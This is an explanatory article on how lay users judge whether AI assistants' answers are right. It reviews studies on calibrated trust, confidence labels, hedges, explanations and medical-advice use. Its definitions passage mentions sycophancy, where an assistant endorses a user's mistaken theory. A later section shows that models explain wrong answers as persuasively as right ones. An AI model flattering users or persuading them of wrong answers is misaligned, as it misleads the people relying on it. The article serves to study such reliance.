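# How lay users judge AI assistants' answers and check them against records

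## What does it mean to trust an AI answer to the right degree?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a chat program that answers questions in ordinary language using a large language model, which is a statistical model of written text. Many assistants can also search the web or carry out tasks. People consult them about symptoms, taxes, leases and polling places, usually as lay users, meaning people without expert knowledge of the subject. A lay user therefore has to decide whether to believe an answer she could not have produced herself. Engineers and psychologists studied a similar decision in pilots and factory operators long before chatbots existed. Philosophers have worked on an older version of the problem, which is how an outsider can tell which expert to believe.

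### How an assistant produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that might come next in a text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, repeating these steps a hundred or more times to produce a paragraph. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes where the probabilities come from. The developer first adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. Further training then changes the same weights to move the output towards what human raters judge helpful, harmless or honest. After that, the weights stay fixed while people use the product. Model memory is whatever the model can state from its training without looking anything up. Lin describes it as a lossy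 and biased compression of the training text, not a table of facts.

Suppose a user asks how many days she has to contest a parking ticket in her town. If the AI's training text contained the town's rule many times, the most likely tokens may well give the right number. If it contained the rule once or never, some number is still the most likely, perhaps the one for a bigger city, and the sentence reads just as smoothly. A plausible statement that is false or has no basis in any source is called a hallucination.

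Assistants that search usually use retrieval-augmented generation, which Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) describe in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*. The system finds documents that match the question, adds them to the text that the model receives, and instructs the model to answer from them. These documents may include the town's own page on parking. Lin cites a test in which retrieved material improved the factual accuracy of GPT-4, a model from 2023, by 33 to 49 percent.

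The final step, however, is still next-token prediction, which does not guarantee that the sentence matches the page. The search may also have returned last year's rule, or one from another town with the same name. Sadeddine and colleagues warn that such systems can attribute invented statements to a real source or invent the source too.

Whether an assistant searches for an answer or generates it from model memory, the wording reveals little about whether the answer is correct. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) note in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these answers are often fluent and convincing even when wrong. A clerk who is unsure of a deadline will often hesitate, which warns the person at the counter that the date may be wrong. An assistant's fluency comes from its training on text and is present whether or not the date is correct. According to research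 that Lin reviews, users also mistake generation for search, so they may believe that the assistant looked up a figure that came entirely from model memory.

### Trust and reliance

Research on chatbots still borrows much of its vocabulary from *Trust in automation* (2004), a review by John Lee and Katrina See. Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, which for an AI assistant means acting on an answer or adopting it, regardless of how the user feels about the assistant.

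Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, and a tenant with a filing deadline tonight may follow an answer she does not much trust. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and concluded that participants' ratings of their own trust do not necessarily show whether they relied on the advice appropriately.

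Trust in an AI answer is calibrated when it rises and falls with how likely the answer is to be right. Lee and See call too much trust "overtrust" and link it to misuse of a machine; they call too little "distrust" and link it to disuse. In their example of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. As an example of disuse, they describe paper mills where operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

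If an assistant is right 80% of the time, a user who gives every answer 80% confidence has the right average level of trust but cannot tell which answers are more likely to be right. Lee and See have two further terms for what she lacks. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability, and specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A user whose trust is highly specific might trust an assistant to convert ounces to grams but doubt it on town by-laws, and might reconsider both judgments after the developer replaces the model.

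Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, and 11% reported that they adjust their trust to the situation. One participant trusted the information fully when a mistake would not matter, and only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. This is sensible as caution but muddled as an estimate of accuracy, because the chance that a given answer is right does not depend on what the user plans to do with it. The stakes should instead change the threshold, which is how high that chance must be before the user acts on the answer. Calibration concerns only the user's estimate of the chance, while reliance also depends on the threshold.

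### Counting the errors

Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. For example, suppose a user receives 100 answers, of which 80 are right. She accepts 90 of them, 75 right and 15 wrong, and rejects the other 10, of which 5 are right and 5 are wrong. She has overrelied on the AI 15 times and underrelied on it 5 times.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
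|---|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| User rejects | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Her overreliance rate is the share of wrong answers she accepted, 15/20 = 75%. Her underreliance rate is the share of right answers she rejected, 5/80 = 6.25%. Her overall accuracy is the share of all her accept-or-reject decisions that were correct, (75 + 5)/100 = 80%.

That 80% looks respectable, but a user who accepted all 100 answers unread would score 80% too, with an overreliance rate of 100%. So would a much warier user who accepted 65 of the right answers and only 5 of the wrong ones; her rates are 25% for overreliance and 18.75% for underreliance. Three quite different habits produce the same score. The reason is visible when one writes accuracy in terms of the two error rates:

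accuracy = 0.8 × (1 − underreliance) + 0.2 × (1 − overreliance)

Right answers outnumber wrong ones by four to one, so a percentage point of underreliance counts four times as much as a point of overreliance. This distortion grows as the assistant gets more accurate. If 95 answers in 100 are right, a user who accepts all of them is 95% accurate but catches no errors.

The same thing happened in a real experiment. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the system's overall verdict. Others also saw the two assessments behind it, one based on photographs and the other on technical specifications. Those who saw the extra information accepted right advice more often (74.7% of the time, versus 69.8%), but they also overrelied more, accepting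 wrong advice about 64% of the time, versus 58%. Their accuracy was still about two points higher because most of the advice was right, though the difference was too small for the experiment to distinguish from chance. Someone who looked only at accuracy might have concluded that the extra information made people better judges.

Published rates are not always comparable, because researchers divide by different totals. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses wrong advice and right advice as the two denominators, as in the table above, but counts only the cases in which the user's first decision differed from the AI's. The quiz teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help, and the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out correct. The 1.7% is a share of correct human answers, so it isn't comparable to the 75% above. Recording first decisions is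 useful because, as Raees and Papangelis explain, a person who accepts right advice may already have held the same view. But a lay user who asks about a parking deadline often has no first answer to record, so the simple table is the natural choice for her.

The two errors also differ in how much harm they do. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) makes this argument for ASHAs, community health workers in India. A worker who rejects a correct answer falls back on her training, her supervisor and her peers, whereas one who acts on an incorrect answer may give the wrong dose. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one. The first user in the example then incurs 15 × 10 + 5 = 155 units of harm and the wary user 5 × 10 + 15 = 65, though they are equally accurate. For a person with no clinic nearby and nobody to ask, rejecting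 a right answer may do more harm than accepting a wrong one, because she has little to fall back on.

### The novice and the experts

All of this arithmetic requires knowing which answers were right, which the lay user doesn't know when she has to decide. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) raises a similar problem about people: when two putative experts disagree, can a novice have good reason to believe one over the other while remaining a novice? She can't use her own opinions on the subject because she has none that she trusts. Goldman considers five kinds of evidence she might use instead: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts (including credentials), evidence of the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

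AI assistants offer plenty of arguments, but many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell for herself whether they are true. She can still watch how a debate between experts goes. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages a rebuttal, that is some sign of the first expert's superior expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies are a much weaker sign, since coached witnesses and practised debaters give them too. Assistants reply this way all the time. A chat also normally has no opposing expert, and if the user asks for the other side of the case, the same model writes it.

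Agreement between sources adds evidence only when the sources are at least partly independent, as Goldman shows with probabilities. Suppose a claim starts at even odds and an expert is four times as likely to assert it if it is true as if it is false. Her assertion moves the odds to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. A second expert of the same quality who reached the view independently moves them to 16 to 1, or about 94%. A disciple who repeats the first expert whether she is right or wrong adds no evidence, so the probability stays at 80%. A second answer from the same assistant may likewise add none. In the car-price experiment, the photograph and specification assessments came from the same model, so their agreement was not independent. When the two agreed, displaying them cut rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%, although Mishra and colleagues had arranged for the system to be no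 more accurate on those cases than on the others.

A chat window shows little third-party appraisal of the assistant. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) mentions peer review and penalties for intellectual dishonesty among the institutional mechanisms that support human experts' credibility. Developers and outside testers do publish scores for models, but a user has to find them elsewhere, and a model's score on a medical exam is only a loose guide to how well it will answer one particular question. Interests that could bias an answer are also hard to see from inside a conversation. To show how much interests can matter, Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A user can at least bear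 in mind that a company built the assistant and benefits when she keeps using it.

Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can check one because a claim that only experts can judge now may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there on that date can look up and see. A novice can therefore score an expert's past predictions once the outcomes are known. No AI assistant displays such a score beside its answers. A user could keep her own, but it would cover only the questions whose answers later became clear to her, and an assistant's good results on recipes would be weak evidence that it is reliable on tax.

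So the chat window mostly offers plenty of argument and a kind of agreement that may be worth nothing as evidence. But for many everyday questions, Goldman's novice can look for herself, as the person in Santa Fe does. The deadline for the parking ticket is probably printed on the ticket. A record is a document or log, such as a statute, a bank statement or a sent email, that fixes a fact independently of the assistant and of the user's memory. Where a record exists, the user can compare the answer with it and need not decide how far to trust the assistant. Many questions, such as what is causing a pain in the knee, have no such record.

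Other terms describe how an assistant addresses the user or declines to answer. Warmth is language that signals friendliness and good intent towards the user. Sycophancy is agreeing with or praising the user more than the evidence warrants, such as by endorsing her theory that the ticket is void because the officer misspelled her street. Abstention is declining to answer for lack of knowledge or evidence, and some models abstain far more readily than others. A policy refusal is declining a request because a rule or value forbids it, whether or not the model could answer.

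## How do people judge whether an answer is right?

Users who do not look an answer up can judge it by its wording, by what they already believe and by how earlier answers turned out. Researchers have tested how well this works by giving people answers they could not check and asking which ones were right. In most of these experiments, people did only a little better than chance.

### Telling right from wrong without a source

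*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, computed from its token probabilities. For multiple-choice questions, the model's confidence was the probability of the letter it chose relative to the other letters. For trivia questions, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of "true" relative to "false". In the first experiment, 122 people each read 40 questions with the model's answer and its ordinary explanation, then estimated the chance that each answer was right without seeing the model's confidence.

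The researchers then measured how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The models' confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, and people's confidence scored between 0.59 and 0.60. The token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to people.

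People also overestimated the models. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants' stated confidence differed from the model's accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average. The choice of questions may explain part of this gap. The researchers chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and participants could not know that the set was unusually hard. AUC doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, so the hard questions don't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

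All three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o) are old, and current ones would get many more of these questions right. But in experiments from 2026 that used newer models or deliberately wrong answers, people still had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates hard science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants who saw only the answer accepted 60% of the right ones and 54% of the wrong ones.

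In *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied people who could consult a chatbot while they reasoned. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), they secretly programmed the chatbot to give either the correct answer or a confident-sounding wrong one. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that the 359 participants in one experiment followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time.

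These acceptance rates can be put on the same scale as AUC. Suppose a user sees one right answer and one wrong answer and must say which is right. If she accepts only one of them, she picks that one; if she accepts both or rejects both, she tosses a coin. Her chance of picking correctly is

½ × (1 + share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

This comes to 0.53 for the exam problems and 0.56 for Shaw and Nave's experiment. Their participants accepted far more of what the AI told them, but were hardly better at telling when to accept it.

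People can do better than this on some material. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 US adults true and deliberately false answers, written by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. Participants rated the true answers about 0.8 points more accurate on a five-point scale. The gap was about 0.9 points for people who tolerate uncertainty well and 0.7 for people who dislike it. In a brain-recording study of 27 people, *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents* (2026), participants recognised hallucinated content with 84% accuracy. Results probably vary this much because only some false statements clash with common knowledge.

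### Fluency, length and tone

The fluency of an answer is not a reliable guide to its correctness, as the parking-ticket example showed. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated several models' answers to medical questions. The physicians rated some models clearly higher than others, while the laypeople rated them all about equally well. The ChatGPT answers that the physicians rated more accurate and complete tended to be harder for the laypeople to understand. Ten lay raters are too few to settle the matter, but the result suggests that people should be wary of treating readability as a sign of quality.

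Length does not indicate correctness either. In their second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations of different lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, and a third kind stated only the answer and the model's confidence, in about nine words. The 179 participants were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement.

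Detail may be slightly more useful than length. Some of Palod and colleagues' participants saw the full reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that the model generates before its answer. They accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with 60% for people who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted 54% of the wrong answers. Palod and colleagues call such traces persuasive but not informative. Their figures suggest that the traces helped a little, though with 25 people in each group the difference could easily be due to chance.

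A confident tone would be a good cue if it matched the model's confidence, and people do respond to it. Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording from "I am sure" through "I am somewhat sure" to "I am not sure", and participants' confidence fell at each step. The researchers had assigned these phrases without regard to how likely the answer was to be right. When they later analysed only the ratings where the phrase happened to match the model's confidence, participants' confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy, and participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

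This was a simulation, and no participant used an assistant that worked this way. Participants also did not answer the multiple-choice questions more accurately when the wording matched. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but did not know enough to replace it with a correct one. A user at home has an advantage, because a doubtful tone can prompt her to look for a record.

It is also hard to match words to probabilities, because readers take the same hedge to mean different things. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewrites a model's answer with hedges chosen to fit its reliability. The program improved calibration on newer open models, but language models, not people, rated how confident each hedge sounded.

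An assistant's tone can also affect how sure people are of themselves. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants' confidence in their own judgments followed the confidence an AI expressed. Those who had used a highly confident AI stayed more confident after the AI was removed.

Simply having an answer available can have a similar effect. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model nearly always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from about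 30 to 76, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Paying participants ten cents for a right answer and deducting ten for a wrong one helped somewhat, but those with AI still got only 17% right, well below the 33% for people without it. The experiments show how people behave when AI is wrong and they have little knowledge of their own to check it against. They don't show how often AI misleads people, because newer models such as GPT-5.5 answer many of these film questions correctly.

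### Beliefs, experience and intuition

Comparing an answer with what she already believes helps a user judge it only when her beliefs are accurate. Among Palod and colleagues' participants who saw only the answer, those who said they knew the solution at once judged 80% of answers correctly, compared with 47% for those who said they could not solve the problem. But in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who rated themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better than others at telling right answers from wrong ones. When participants gave a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. So a user probably has better grounds for overruling an assistant when she can answer the particular question than when she only feels knowledgeable about the subject.

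A user's past experience with an assistant gives her the kind of track record Goldman recommends, but it includes only the errors she noticed. The user in the earlier table accepted 90 answers out of 100 when only 80 were right. If she never learns which of her decisions were mistaken, she will think the assistant is right 90% of the time. In Ryser and colleagues' survey of assistant users, 68% said they had come across a hallucination, 14% were unsure and 18% said they had not. Some of that 18% may have come across one without noticing.

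Ryser and colleagues also asked how hallucinations had affected people's trust. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%. They interpret this as context-sensitive calibration, since most people kept using assistants but became more careful about where they used them. But the survey did not measure how accurate the assistants' answers were. Someone whose trust stayed the same may have expected errors all along, or may have ignored good evidence. The figures also partly reflect the survey itself, because some participants had not heard of hallucinations until it showed them an example, and one wrote that "every answer AI has ever given me" now felt insecure.

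Trust can also grow with use. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed between 19 and 32 people in each of three waves. The share who believed an AI's results on simple problems were all correct rose from 22% to 48%. The groups were tiny, and the tools may have improved between waves.

Experience should be more useful when people find out promptly whether they were right. In another of Shaw and Nave's experiments, half of the 450 participants received a 20-cent bonus and were told instantly whether each response was correct. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that this raised the rejection of wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Because participants received the money and the feedback together, the experiment doesn't show which one caused the increase. People seldom get such feedback in everyday use.

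Some people judge by intuition, a quick feeling that something is off. Among Ryser and colleagues' participants who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them by poor content and 5% by intuition or common sense. The researchers recommend using intuition when checking isn't possible, but warn that it can create unwarranted confidence. Lay users can spot an obviously absurd answer by intuition, but they are unlikely to sense that a 21-day deadline should be 28 days.

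Palod and colleagues' data suggest that finding a reasoning trace helpful is only a weak sign that the answer is right. Participants accepted 87% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 36% when they did not. The published rates imply that about 55% of the answers in the first group were right, against 44% in the second. Acceptance therefore differed by 51 percentage points, while accuracy differed by about 11. People also differ in how easily a case for an answer persuades them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), low enjoyment of effortful thinking was the trait most clearly linked to being persuaded.

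### Where medical advice gets lost

Most of these experiments gave participants the question, but a person with a symptom has to describe it first and then decide what to do. Bean, Payne and colleagues examined this whole process in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomized study of 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

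Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all models from 2024 or earlier. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

When given the full written scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using models, and their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models.

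| A relevant condition appears in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model's conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop in the table comes largely from what users told the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words; one was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

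The second drop concerns judgment and is at least as large. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have scored about 34%, so the participants' selection added less than five percentage points. One participant explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Another took a more promising approach and held back some information, then used it to test the model's suggestions. However, the model may need that information to find the right condition.

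Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the models tested already named the right conditions when they had all the facts. Tests without real users can miss the trouble people have using these models. When Bean and colleagues had language models play the patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did.

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the untested stage in which a patient must work out what is worth mentioning. Medical exams skip this stage because they supply a finished case. Doctors close the gap by taking a history. The paper cites a classic outpatient study in which the referral letter and the history were enough to reach the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients.

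The way a patient frames the problem also affects the answer. Several of Bean and colleagues' participants asked closed questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited what the model could usefully reply. The preformulation paper also cites a test of ChatGPT Health in which the advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when family or friends in the case played down the symptoms. A user who mentions that her husband thinks it is nothing may therefore get a more reassuring answer, and then find it convincing because it agrees with him.

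## Do confidence labels and explanations help people judge?

In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the models' token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people did. Developers could show users some of that information, for instance by printing "85% confident" under an answer. They could also add reasons, links or warnings. Researchers have tested all of these, and most change how much people believe an answer, but fewer help people work out which answers to believe.

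### What "85% confident" could mean

Suppose an assistant tells the user with the parking ticket how long she has to contest it, where to send the form and what it costs, and "85% confident" appears below the answer. The figure could be the chance that the answer is right. If so, about 85 of every 100 answers with this figure should be right, which a tester could check.

The figure could instead be the share of the answer that is right. An answer with nine true statements and a wrong deadline is 90% right, but the user would miss her chance to contest the ticket. Or the figure could measure how closely the answer follows the page the assistant retrieved. A perfect copy of last year's rule would score 100% but might give the wrong date.

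The same answer can score differently on these measures. If it contains ten statements, each with an independent 98% chance of being true, on average 98% of the statements are true, but the chance that all ten are true is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%.

Users mix up the possible meanings of a confidence percentage. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight American AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. All eight thought it was important to know how confident the chatbot was. But some took a percentage to be the chance that the response was correct, while others took it to be the proportion of the response that was accurate or based on the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already double-checked the answer, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several people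 switched between meanings during a single interview.

Eight interviews are too few to show how common each reading is. But as Warren and colleagues point out, someone who takes "85% confident" to mean "already verified" will probably check less than someone who takes it to mean "85% likely to be correct". Most of the eight interviewees preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact. Others objected that a percentage is vague unless the user knows how the system calculated it.

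### Labels before and after the truth comes out

Warren and colleagues then ran an experiment with 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person spent at least 30 seconds studying one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block pushed across a frictionless surface, or the dose of labetalol, a blood-pressure drug. The researchers chose these topics to represent low, medium and high stakes, based partly on a survey they had run. Some people saw a right answer and others a wrong one, such as a starting dose of 500 mg twice daily instead of 100 mg.

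One group saw only the answer. The other groups also saw one of five indicators:

- a small label reading "high confidence" or "low confidence"
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence, such as "Plant experts agree on this approach"

High and low confidence indicators each appeared with both right and wrong answers, so participants could not tell from them whether an answer was right. Participants rated the chatbot on five-point scales. They then saw on the next screen whether the answer was right, and rated their trust and overall impression again.

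The table gives the differences as Cohen's d, the gap between two groups' average ratings divided by the typical spread of ratings within a group. Researchers usually consider a d of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

| Difference in ratings | Before the reveal | After the reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Trust: right vs. wrong answers | 0.08 | 1.94 |
| Overall impression: right vs. wrong answers | 0.12 | 2.40 |
| Trust: largest reliable gap between two indicators | 0.16 | none |
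| Overall impression: largest reliable gap between two indicators | 0.20 | none |

Before the reveal, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 on average and wrong answers at 3.63 (Cohen's d = 0.16). This is an AUC of about 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, the average rating was 3.77 when it showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence. The indicator was arbitrary, but it changed ratings about as much as the correctness of the answer did.

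The kind of indicator made little difference. Small labels and source icons led to slightly more trust than percentages, even though most of the interviewees had preferred percentages. These comparisons may understate how much people used the indicators, because they average over high and low confidence. If an indicator raised trust when it showed high confidence and lowered trust when it showed low confidence, the average could be the same as with no indicator.

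People trusted medical answers less than gardening answers (d = 0.25). Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence indicators had weaker effects on medical questions, where users most want them, but they found no reliable interaction between topic and confidence level in their analysis of perceived accuracy.

The effects of the indicators vanished after the reveal because a confidence label is only evidence about whether an answer is right, and people who already know that no longer need the evidence. Labels may still help users at home, who usually have to act before they learn the truth. But the effects were small even before the reveal, which is more discouraging than their vanishing afterward.

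Confidence had one small effect on trust, which fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. These averages combine right answers, which raised trust, with wrong answers, which lowered it by much more.

Each participant saw one static screenshot and had nothing to decide or lose. Someone who used an assistant with well-calibrated labels every day might learn how much to trust an "85%" label, but this experiment could not test that.

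### "I'm not sure, but..."

An assistant can also express doubt in words, and small changes in wording can greatly affect how often people rely on its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began with "I'm pretty confident it's".

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested whether phrases expressing uncertainty in an AI's answers lead people to better answers. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The others saw answers collected from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023, half of them wrong. For one of these groups, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". Another group saw impersonal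 hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge.

People who saw AI answers without hedges got 64% of the questions right. First-person hedges raised this to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 68%, but that gain could be due to chance. First-person hedges reduced overreliance on the AI but did not remove it. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 33% of the time with unhedged answers, 48% with first-person hedges and 65% with no AI.

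The randomly placed hedges helped, probably in part because they led people to check elsewhere. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Steyvers and colleagues' participants had nowhere to look, so they could only lower their confidence.

Looking elsewhere was also a good idea with an AI that was wrong half the time. A better assistant would need to hedge more selectively. In the impersonal group, people answered correctly 94.8% of the time when a right answer had no hedge and 83.1% when it had one. For wrong answers, the hedge raised their accuracy from 32.8% to 48.0%. If an answer has probability p of being right, adding a hedge changes the user's expected accuracy, in percentage points, by

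15.2 × (1 − p) − 11.7 × p

This is positive only when p is below about 57%. For an answer that is 95% likely to be right, hedging would lead to a net loss of about 10 points. The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a better assistant and that all mistakes are equally harmful. For a drug dose, a user might reasonably want a warning even when p is much higher.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. Participants' average intention to rely on it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale, and one complained that it was "very non-committal". Developers who want people to keep using their product therefore have some reason to leave these hedges out.

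### Why explanations can make wrong answers more believable

An explanation seems more useful than a label because the user can inspect the reasons. In a 2025 paper, Kim and colleagues tested explanations with 308 people, who each answered eight difficult factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and the researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

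Palod and colleagues asked participants to judge answers to hard exam problems and compared different types of explanation. They tested the answer alone, the full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it. The last column of the table gives the chance that a user can pick the right answer from a pair, calculated with the earlier formula.

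| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Chance of picking the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Kim and colleagues** | | | |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |
| **Palod and colleagues** | | | |
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
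| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Some of the figures are below 50% because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the wrong answers often sounded more plausible. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 percentage points and with wrong answers by about 5.

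How the researchers produced the explanations helps show why this happens. For each question, they asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and why the wrong answer was correct, and it did both. In Goldman's example, an expert's assertion was useful evidence because she was four times as likely to make it if it was true as if it was false. If a model can explain a wrong answer as convincingly as a right one, that ratio is one to one, and a claim that started at even odds should stay there.

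People nevertheless tend to treat an explanation as a sign of competence, especially when they lack the time or knowledge to examine it. Training may strengthen this effect, because human raters often prefer longer, more detailed responses, and training on their preferences pushes models towards explanations people find satisfying.

People can also believe that an explanation shows how the AI reached its answer when it doesn't. In Palod and colleagues' study, a separate model wrote the one-sided arguments after the first model had answered. Yet in 83% of cases, participants said these arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 57% for the first model's own reasoning trace.

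Explanations are more useful when they contain something the reader can check. Three of the twelve explanations that Kim and colleagues used for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. Participants still accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so other features of those questions may explain some of the gap.

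*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than doing the task unaided. Checking the answer in the Brazil example takes one division, but checking a legal argument may require reading the law, the work the user hoped to avoid.

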